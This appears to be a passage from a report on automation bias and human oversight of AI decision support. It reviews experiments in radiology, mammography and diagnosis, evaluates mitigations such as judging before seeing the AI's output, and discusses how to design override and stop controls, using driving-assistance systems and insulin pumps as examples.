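An explanation helps an overseer only if it makes a wrong output easier to recognise, and many explanations do not. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) used tasks on which people and AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was positive. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) found that people who could see how a simple model priced apartments were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

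Clinicians also seem to be misled by biased AI advice. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases with chest X-rays. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

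*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a reason for such results. Most explanations describe how a model reached its answer, but an overseer needs to know whether the answer is correct. The paper illustrates the difference with a maze. If an AI reports only that a route to the exit exists, a person has to trust it, ignore it or solve the maze alone. If it draws the route, the person can trace the line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall, without the long search needed to find a route.

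The same kind of explanation can pass this test on one task and fail it on another. If a system answers "Where was Albert Einstein born?" and highlights the sentence "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer from the highlight alone. If it labels a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader still has to check the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to pan the film. Fok and Weld give two reasons why the second type of explanation seldom exposes errors. The system may give a credible reason for a wrong answer or a bad reason for a right one. In the latter case, the overseer may reject the right answer or, at best, has to solve the problem from scratch.

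To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published experiments on AI advice with explanations. In 21 of them, people helped by the AI did no better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In three others they did better, but they also did so when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. Explanations clearly helped only in the remaining five, which are also the only tasks that Fok and Weld classify as allowing the user to verify the answer. These include trivia questions, encyclopedia look-ups and mazes. The match is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were public, and verifiability is a matter of degree, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment designed to test the idea.

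### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues ran such experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). They argue that people who accept wrong advice are often making a choice, weighing the effort of checking it against the benefit of being right. On this view, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the advice take much less effort than doing the task alone.

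The 731 participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only its answer, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

- In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In large mazes, where solving the puzzle alone was hard work, it reduced over-reliance.
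- Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same route but did no better than showing no explanation. People had to map each word onto the maze, which took about as much effort as they were trying to avoid.
- In a group of 15, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer.
- A bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze, instead of one cent, also reduced over-reliance.

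These results support the argument about effort, though a maze is an unusually favourable case. Every wrong explanation contained a flaw that anyone could recognise, whereas a heat map over a suspicious-looking but harmless patch has none. The blue line is also hard to copy in other systems. A simple rule can detect that a route crosses a wall, but the CT software can't flag bleeds it has failed to detect. Providers can use the idea where independent rules exist, for example by marking a recommended drug dose in red when it exceeds the legal maximum.

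The CT software's outline around a suspected bleed is a good explanation of a flag because a radiologist can check the marked area for blood in perhaps 20 seconds. An unflagged scan has no equivalent, since no outline could prove that there is no bleed. The maze has the same asymmetry, because a failed route doesn't show that no other route exists. The outline therefore helps with the 45 false alerts but doesn't help with the ten missed bleeds, where the radiologist still needs the full three minutes.

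Fok and Weld also argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's accuracy about how the model works matters less than whether the user can verify the answer with it. A doctor can check an answer against a correct citation even if the model found the answer some other way. This is reasonable for a radiologist with one scan, but less so for a safety officer who wants to know why the software fails on a new scanner and would be misled by an explanation that doesn't reflect how the software works.

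### Verdict, list or reasoning: an experiment with radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats for AI advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, by now an old model, as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

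Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a single diagnosis. The single diagnosis and the ranked list improved accuracy by 5.0 and 2.5 points over no AI, but neither improvement was clear. How often the radiologists' diagnosis matched the model's is more useful for oversight. The ranges below depend on whether the explanation shown with the diagnosis was correct.

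| Format | Matched the model when it was right | Matched the model when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (first item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians to find and correct the model's errors. The results support this when reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone, because radiologists repeated wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making them more willing to accept correct advice.

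Some groups also received better advice than others. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and on 15 when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right on 13. Reasoning still came out ahead after statistical adjustment for this difference, but its advantage was no longer significant on the cases where GPT-4 was either right in every format or wrong in every format. Spitzer and colleagues point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the advice may have mattered most.

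The poor result for the ranked list is surprising, since doctors learn to think in lists of possible diagnoses. In three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the right diagnosis was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give an impression of completeness and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. The model also failed on different cases in different formats, so the list's errors may have been more tempting. Some radiologists would have made the same mistake without advice. The experiment included only four to seven cases per format where the model was wrong, which is too few to justify abandoning ranked lists, but a provider should test one before assuming that more options lead to more careful thought.

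### Showing the model's two best answers

For questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, Xu and colleagues showed people a shorter list of the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. On the 122 questions used for the final comparison, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with the list, just above the model's own 37.7%.

Showing people the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Although the model was right on only 46 of the 122 questions, those 46 produced about two thirds of the total gain. Seeing the answers mostly helped people adopt correct ones. It did little to help them catch wrong ones, but it didn't measurably make them worse at doing so.

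People also tended to settle on the first answer even when the second was correct, much as the radiologists did. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on tedious tasks, where participants used them as a shortcut. Suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by pointing to one hypothesis to look for in a long text. The participants were members of the public, so experts might do better, particularly on the specialist science questions.

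Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only about the parts the model was unsure about. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts but not at all on deception. For a conversation about gardening, the model produced sub-questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so the interface left out the problem overseers needed to catch.

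### Can clinicians review the basis of a recommendation?

Since 2016, US law has exempted software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. Under the fourth, the software must be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on the exemption, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) notes that the guidance keeps the existing statutory framework.

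To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, identify the input data, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The most important information should come first, to avoid overloading the reader. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

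The CT software can't use the exemption, however good its explanations are. It fails the first criterion because it analyses a medical image, and its alerts also support an urgent decision. The FDA thinks clinicians making time-critical decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still hasn't defined "time-critical".

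The FDA's exclusion of urgent decisions is consistent with the maze experiments, in which people checked less when checking took more effort. Its reasoning is stronger than the evidence it cites, since it supports its claim that urgency increases automation bias with only one conference paper from 2004.

For decisions that aren't urgent, the evidence supports the FDA's expectation only for some software. One of the agency's examples is software that lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient's data match each criterion in a clinical guideline. A doctor can compare the data with the criteria in a minute, so a wrong match is easy to see. But if the software gives a risk score from a large statistical model, the doctor won't know whether the score is right for a particular patient, even if the developer describes the training data, the method and the validation results. This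 information helps a hospital choose a product, but it mostly describes the process, and in the experiments explanations of the process seldom helped people catch individual errors.

The guidance also depends on clinicians reading the material. ONC is dropping its own transparency requirements partly because it doubts that clinicians read such material. The FDA says developers may "in some cases" need usability tests to show that they meet the criterion, so other developers may be able to rely on documents alone.

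Its third criterion raises a similar problem. Software that gives a prioritised list of options can qualify, but software that gives a specific diagnosis generally can't. However, the agency doesn't intend to enforce its rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists repeated the model's errors more than twice as often with a ranked list as with a single diagnosis. This casts doubt on the assumption behind the preference for lists, that choosing among options keeps clinicians using their own judgement.

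In 2026, the FDA asked for public feedback on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, so it may revisit some of these questions for newer systems. Meanwhile, developers can test the supporting material themselves. They can give two groups of clinicians the same recommendations, including known errors, show the supporting material to only one group, and count how many of the errors each group rejects.

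## Reducing over-reliance on AI outputs

Agreeing with the CT software is usually sensible, because it is right on 945 of every 1,000 scans. Automation bias does harm on the other 55, where commission errors (accepting a false alert) are easier to prevent than omission errors (overlooking a bleed the software missed). A false alert outlines a patch for the radiologist to check, but when the software misses a bleed, the radiologist sees no reason on the screen to look harder at that scan than at the other 864 unflagged ones.

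### Why people follow wrong outputs

People check a system less once they have seen it get many cases right, so trust is the obvious cause of over-reliance, though the trust they report may be a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether moisture had damaged the skin around a wound. Participants worked first without help and then with AI recommendations, some of which were wrong. The odds of a correct answer were ten times as high with a correct recommendation as with a wrong one, and stated trust in AI made no clear difference. Gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so adding the AI had no clear overall effect.

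With an odds ratio of ten, people who were right half the time with wrong advice would be right 91% of the time with correct advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education, describes the same result as a tenfold rise in probability, which is impossible from any starting point above 10%. The experiment may have encouraged trust in the advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking), an earlier paper on the task, notes that participants knew they would receive recommendations but not that some could be wrong.

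According to Liu and colleagues, people also defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, which fits the maze experiments. Clinicians sometimes accept a wrong output even when they have the evidence in front of them. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

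There is less evidence on time pressure. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews that found more automation bias when people had to decide quickly. An editorial on the chest X-ray experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, only predicts that clinicians' usual time pressure will make such errors worse.

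The last cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from witness testimony. When the AI was wrong, people who gave a verdict before seeing its assessment came closer to what the testimony indicated than people who saw the assessment first. Advice attributed to a person can have the same effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a critical review of AI in diagnosis, cites an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. Telling staff that "it's only a computer" is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

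### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment on radiologists, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

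| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was, which in practice could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

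The left-hand column shows radiologists' accuracy with correct AI advice, not their accuracy without AI. The difference between the columns therefore combines the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice. An experiment needs readings without AI to separate the two.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial AI tool. The cases deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed. On those, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

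This experiment is the closest to the problem of the ten missed bleeds because it used a real tool and the errors that tool actually made. However, it was small, and every reader did the unaided round first. The results on false prompts also complicate the interpretation. The tool wrongly marked something in 14 cases without cancer, yet readers correctly cleared more of these with the tool (39%) than without it (21%). AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these cases, in which the marks carried suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall the woman before they saw the marks, and only two did afterwards. The low scores may have reassured them.

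If readers became generally less willing to recall women in the second round, they would miss more cancers and also raise fewer false alarms. Eye tracking gives this explanation some support. On the cancers the tool missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second with the tool and 0.47 times without it. This drop of about 6% can hardly explain why detection nearly halved, so some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided against a recall. If so, telling radiologists to "look carefully" would address only part of the problem.

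### Language models and a live copilot

Written advice can mislead physicians even when consulting it is optional. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. One group could consult unaltered ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups used the recommendations.

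Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases. If the errors affected scores only in those cases, they lowered them by about 28 points per case.

The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it has the same limitation as the mammogram experiment. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) used a better comparison. Thirteen family doctors in Madrid held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were chosen to be difficult. In 140 of them, an AI copilot listened in and displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the other 120, the copilot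 ran in the background and the doctor did not see its output.

Doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three more often with the copilot (74.6%) than without it (62.3%), and consultations took 10.7% longer. When the copilot's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), compared with 19 of 47 (40%) for doctors who couldn't see it. Most of the agreement with wrong advice would probably have occurred anyway, and the remaining difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Counting only how often people agree with wrong outputs will therefore overstate automation bias.

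The other consultations show a similar shift. Assuming the copilot's leading suggestion was correct in all of them, doctors agreed with it in 73 of 89 (82%) when they could see it and 47 of 73 (64%) when they couldn't. Seeing a suggestion raised agreement by about 17 percentage points whether it was right or wrong, so the doctors don't seem to have been good at distinguishing right suggestions from wrong ones.

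Cusacovich and colleagues also found that the copilot helped most on the hardest cases and lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on the easiest. This is partly because they defined "easy" by how well doctors had done without the copilot, which left little room for improvement. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the copilot.

### Whether experience protects people

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. About half the estimates were wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step 77.3% of the time with correct estimates and 45.3% with wrong ones. On cases of cancer, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The accuracy of fourth- and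 fifth-year residents hardly changed, at 90.7% with correct estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

That looks like much better protection than the very experienced radiologists had in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, but the AI output was easier to check here. The reports already described what the images showed, and the wrong risk estimates differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. A senior resident who reads a description of an obvious cancer next to "AI estimated malignancy risk: 10%" has little reason to hesitate before rejecting the estimate. The result suggests that experience protects people from gross errors in a subject they know well. It provides little evidence about harder cases, such as a tired radiologist looking for a faint bleed at night.

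### What simulated systems and high error rates can show

Simulated AI lets researchers decide which outputs are wrong, and a high error rate gives them enough wrong outputs to study. If the CT software made errors at its normal rate, a radiologist would have to read 1,000 scans to see ten bleeds that the software missed. These experiments are therefore a good way to show that people can be misled and to compare screen designs.

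Experiments like the mammogram study are a poor way to estimate total harm. Sánchez points out that the AI's suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. If the very experienced radiologists kept the accuracy they had in the experiment after right suggestions and after wrong ones, their overall accuracy would be 71% when 30% of suggestions were wrong, but 80% when 5% were.

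A high error rate can also make automation bias look smaller than it is in practice. People who see an error every few cases may become suspicious, while a radiologist who has seen hundreds of correct results in a row may not, as the flight simulation by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh suggests. Nobody can predict which of these effects will be larger in a particular hospital.

Planted errors may also differ from real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong label to an easy image, but real systems tend to fail on hard images, where the radiologist needs more help and is less likely to notice the mistake.

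The large Swedish screening trial avoids these problems because it tested a real system on real patients, and it found more cancers with AI. The radiology society RSNA reports a smaller reader study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from patients with cancer. The radiologists were more accurate with AI and took no longer. But such averages can hide harm to the patients whose cancers the AI missed. Sánchez adds that researchers usually design trials to be large enough to detect benefit, but seldom large enough to detect harm.

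### Why the radiologist and the software are not independent safeguards

A provider might reason that the software misses 10% of bleeds, a radiologist also misses 10%, and together they miss 10% × 10%, or one bleed in 100. This holds only if the radiologist is as good at finding the bleeds that the software missed as at finding any others. The correct calculation is

share that both miss = share the software misses × share of those that the radiologist then misses

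The two miss rates can be related because the same faint bleeds may be hard for both the software and the radiologist, and because the software's output may change how the radiologist reads. Suppose a radiologist who reads the image first finds 70% of the ten missed bleeds, because they are harder than average, and one who first sees the word "clear" finds only 30%. These figures are invented but not far from the 71% and 39% that Taib and colleagues measured for breast cancers. The table assumes that the radiologist accepts all 90 correct alerts.

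| How the hospital reads 100 bleeds | Found among the software's 10 misses | Found in total | Undiagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist without the software | 7 | 90 | 10 |
| Both, if their errors were unrelated | 9 | 99 | 1 |
| Both, radiologist reads the image first | 7 | 97 | 3 |
| Both, radiologist sees "clear" first | 3 | 93 | 7 |

A provider that multiplied the software's miss rate by the radiologist's would promise one undiagnosed bleed a month instead of the actual seven. The hospital would still find more bleeds with the software (93) than without it (90), because seven patients would benefit while four others, whose bleeds a radiologist would have found unaided, would go undiagnosed. An AI system can therefore improve a hospital's overall results and still cause automation bias, so a good overall result doesn't prove that human oversight works.

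Studies of real head CT scans give mixed evidence on how much the software's errors overlap with those of human readers. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, residents missed 12 bleeds, and the software flagged only six of them. Software that flagged 90% of all bleeds would have flagged about 11 of those 12 if its errors had been unrelated to the residents' errors.

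The evidence on bleeds that the software missed is more reassuring. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool* describes 11 such bleeds after head injuries, nearly all of them minor. The radiologists' final reports caught all 11 and missed only one bleed, which the software had found. With so few cases, radiologists could still be missing about one in four of the bleeds that the software misses in the long run. The result is also evidence about automation bias only if the radiologists saw the software's output while they read the scans. Otherwise, it measures their unaided skill.

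### Judging before seeing the output

The simplest remedy is to hide the output until the radiologist has recorded a finding. In the legal experiments, people who judged first also lost little when the AI was right. People who saw correct advice first appeared to do better in the first experiment, but the difference was no longer clear in the larger second one. Some medical educators already teach this order. Liu and colleagues describe a supervision method in which trainees explain their reasoning before seeing the AI's recommendation.

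Making a judgement before seeing an AI's output protects against over-reliance only if people keep to that judgement. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians gave a diagnosis, saw a language model's answer and then diagnosed again. After a misleading answer, their second diagnosis was often the same or worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't remove the effect. Although these estimates are very imprecise, the CT software should save the radiologist's first finding and prompt for a reason before anyone withdraws a bleed that the software didn't flag.

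If recording a finding takes ten seconds, doing so for 1,000 scans a month adds just under three hours to the 50 hours of reading. Based on the figures in the table, this catches four bleeds that would otherwise be missed. The harder problem is that the queue order still reveals the AI's result. The hospital could make the order less informative by placing some unflagged scans near the front, but each one would delay the flagged scans behind it by about three minutes.

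### Forced pauses and prompts on disagreement

Cognitive forcing measures interrupt quick acceptance of AI outputs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three: people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to request it. Taken together, these measures reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same trade-off and warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance.

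The benefit is also uncertain. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The measures were especially ineffective among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most.

For the CT software, a 20-second pause before each alert opens would take 45 minutes a month. It might reduce commission errors, but it wouldn't help with missed bleeds, because they have no alerts. Pausing on all 865 unflagged scans would take nearly five hours, and radiologists could spend that time without examining the scans. Requiring radiologists to record a finding takes less time and leaves evidence that they made a judgement.

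Once the radiologist has recorded a finding, the software can prompt a second look if its own result differs. This limits the extra effort to a small number of scans, but it can't help when both are wrong in the same way. In the study of residents, such a prompt could have drawn attention to six of the 12 bleeds they missed. The software also raised 101 false alerts. If the residents had cleared all of those scans correctly, they would have had to answer about 18 prompts for each missed bleed flagged.

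Disagreeing with the AI takes time even without a formal prompt. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* cites a study of head CT in which reading took a median of 74 seconds longer when the AI had raised a false alert and 65 seconds longer when it had missed a bleed. At that rate, the CT software's 55 errors would add a little over an hour of reading time a month at the hospital, though some of the extra time may be due to harder scans.

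The prompt should probably appear only when the software flags a patch that the radiologist hasn't reported, because a second look can then find a bleed. If the radiologist reports a bleed on an unflagged scan, the message "the software disagrees" could persuade them to withdraw a correct finding and miss one of the seven bleeds that reading first was meant to catch.

### Showing evidence before a verdict

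The provider can also have the alert outline the suspect patch first and add "bleed suspected" only after the radiologist has classified it. The radiologist still benefits from the software's search but has to make the diagnosis. The evidence for this is indirect. According to RSNA, eye tracking in the study of 150 mammograms showed that radiologists spent more time on areas containing a lesion when they had AI support. *AI Watchdog* reports that partial AI solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. It therefore seems better to delay the software's conclusion than to withhold some of the evidence.

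This order adds little work for 135 alerts, but again it does not help with unflagged scans. Leaving out the word "clear" may not be enough for those scans, because detection still fell in the experiment by Taib and colleagues, where the cancers also had no mark.

### Training with examples of failure

General training did not prevent automation bias in the Pakistani trial. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the bias somewhat, but the size of any reduction is unknown.

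Letting people experience the system's failures looks more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who saw the aid sometimes fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. It was a small laboratory experiment, and people who check more don't always catch more errors.

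For the CT software, the provider could collect 30 scans in which the software missed a bleed, have each radiologist read them mixed in with ordinary scans, and then show what the software missed. If the software usually misses thin bleeds along the surface of the brain, radiologists learn to look there. Reading a set of 120 scans at three minutes each would take each radiologist six hours. The provider has to replace the scans after each major update because a new version may fail on different ones.

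### Warnings

A permanent notice such as "AI can make mistakes" gives no information about the specific case, but a warning that changes from case to case can. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

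The trial shows that warnings can help physicians who have already had training. It doesn't show how much the benchmark figure and the traffic light each contributed, because the treated group got both. The traffic light is a second opinion from other models, and the experiment favoured it because the researchers had inserted the errors themselves. Other models could probably recognise these errors more easily than mistakes that language models tend to share. In a real hospital, some wrong recommendations would get a green light, which might make physicians even less likely to question them.

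RSNA reports that Dratsch has suggested other measures, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The mammogram experiment tested none of these measures.

### When people reject correct outputs

Every measure that makes people more sceptical can also make them reject correct outputs. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians worked on difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Sánchez gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, although the model scored 92% alone. One possible explanation, which the trial didn't test, is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's output could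 strengthen that tendency, so they need to seriously reconsider their judgement after seeing it.

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* that rejecting good advice does more harm in that field than accepting bad advice. This is plausible for any system that is right much more often than it is wrong, because people have far more correct outputs to reject than incorrect ones to accept. In the CT example, a radiologist who is first shown "clear" finds 93 of the 100 bleeds. If the same radiologist also rejects one correct alert in 20, the total falls to between 88 and 89, below the 90 found without software.

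The same problem limits the benefit of making the software more sensitive. According to AuntMinnie, the NHS study recommends that vendors reduce missed cancers first, because readers can dismiss false prompts. But it also warns against adding prompts, because median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no prompts to 34 seconds with four or more.

Suppose the provider lowers the CT software's threshold so that it finds 95 of 100 bleeds instead of 90, and false alerts rise from 45 to 135. Radiologists who accept every correct alert, and find 30% of the five bleeds it misses, would diagnose 96 or 97. But only 41% of alerts would be correct, down from 67%. If that leads radiologists to reject one correct alert in 20, they would diagnose about 92, slightly fewer than before the change.

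## Designing override and stop controls

A radiologist who recognises a wrong result from CT software needs a way to act on it. The four powers in Article 14(4) of the European Commission's text (disregard, override, reverse and stop) need different on-screen controls because their effects differ in scope. Ignoring a flag affects one scan, whereas stopping the software changes the order of every scan in the queue.

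| | Disregard | Override | Reverse | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Read on past a false flag | Report a bleed on an unflagged scan | Call off the stroke team after a false alert | Switch off the software's queue order |
| Visibility | No control to find | Beside the result | Beside a list of what the system has already done | Same place on every screen |
| Effort compared with accepting | None | About the same | More, but one action starts every correction | One action |
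| Confirmation | None | None, if the radiologist can change it back | Show who will get the correction, then ask once | None if the safe state is harmless, otherwise a deliberate movement such as holding the button |
| Feedback | Flag stays visible, marked "not used" | New finding appears at once | Shows who has received the correction and who hasn't | "Stopped", and who now does the work |
| Downstream | An unanswered flag triggers nothing by itself | Report, queue and alerts all use the new finding | Everyone who acted on the old result hears of the change | Pending scans return to the ordinary queue |

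The effort a control requires matters most for overrides. If accepting a result takes one click but overriding it means filling in six compulsory fields, a tired radiologist has a reason to accept every doubtful result. The hospital can still ask for an explanation, but the new finding should take effect first. The exception is when a radiologist withdraws a finding of a bleed, because a short delay may prevent a missed bleed.

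If a doctor has already given a patient a drug because the AI system wrongly flagged a problem, no control can undo that. The provider therefore has to list the effects of each output in advance and work out which ones a correction can still undo.

Assisted driving has the most detailed rules on these controls, although Article 14 doesn't apply to cars directly because they have their own approval law. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. In its original version, the driver takes back control of the speed by braking harder than the system, which may not resume until the driver takes a separate action. But after the driver uses the accelerator, the system resumes by itself. Overriding the steering may take no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

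*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports findings on Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control with automatic steering. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its automatic steering off, whereas other manufacturers' systems paused and resumed by themselves. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from steering at all.

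An override also gives a person's input priority when that input is a mistake. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) reports on a Tesla crash that killed a woman in her home. According to federal investigators, the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. Logs need to record both the system's commands and the person's so that investigators can tell which caused the harm.

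### Why "off" may not be safe

Some pumps use readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the insulin they give a person with type 1 diabetes. If the wearer suspects an error and stops the pump, the insulin already under the skin keeps working for several hours, so blood sugar can keep falling. Because pumps deliver only fast-acting insulin, a wearer who leaves the pump off runs short of insulin and can become dangerously ill within hours.

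The safe state depends on the fault. If the sensor has failed, an insulin pump can return to the fixed rate set by a doctor. If blood sugar is low, the pump should pause delivery for a limited time and sound an alarm. The wearer can't tell from a button marked only "stop" which of these will happen, so the screen has to show the new state and when it will end.

Switching off only part of a car's driving automation can be more dangerous than switching off all of it. NHTSA identified 111 crashes in which the driver appeared to have accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering while the cruise control stayed on, so the car maintained its speed without steering to stay in its lane. Of the 55 crashes investigators examined in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

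Regulation 171 guards against some of this. When the driver switches the system off, the car must not automatically fall back to another system that keeps it moving or steering. After a failure, the system must reduce its assistance gradually where that is safe. If the driver doesn't respond to warnings, it must bring the car to a safe stop. Cars that can change lanes with the driver's confirmation must also be able to move towards a slower or emergency lane on a highway, when that is possible and safe.

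### Fitting the response into the time available

An intervention comes in time only if:

time to detect + understand + decide + act + system response < time before harm

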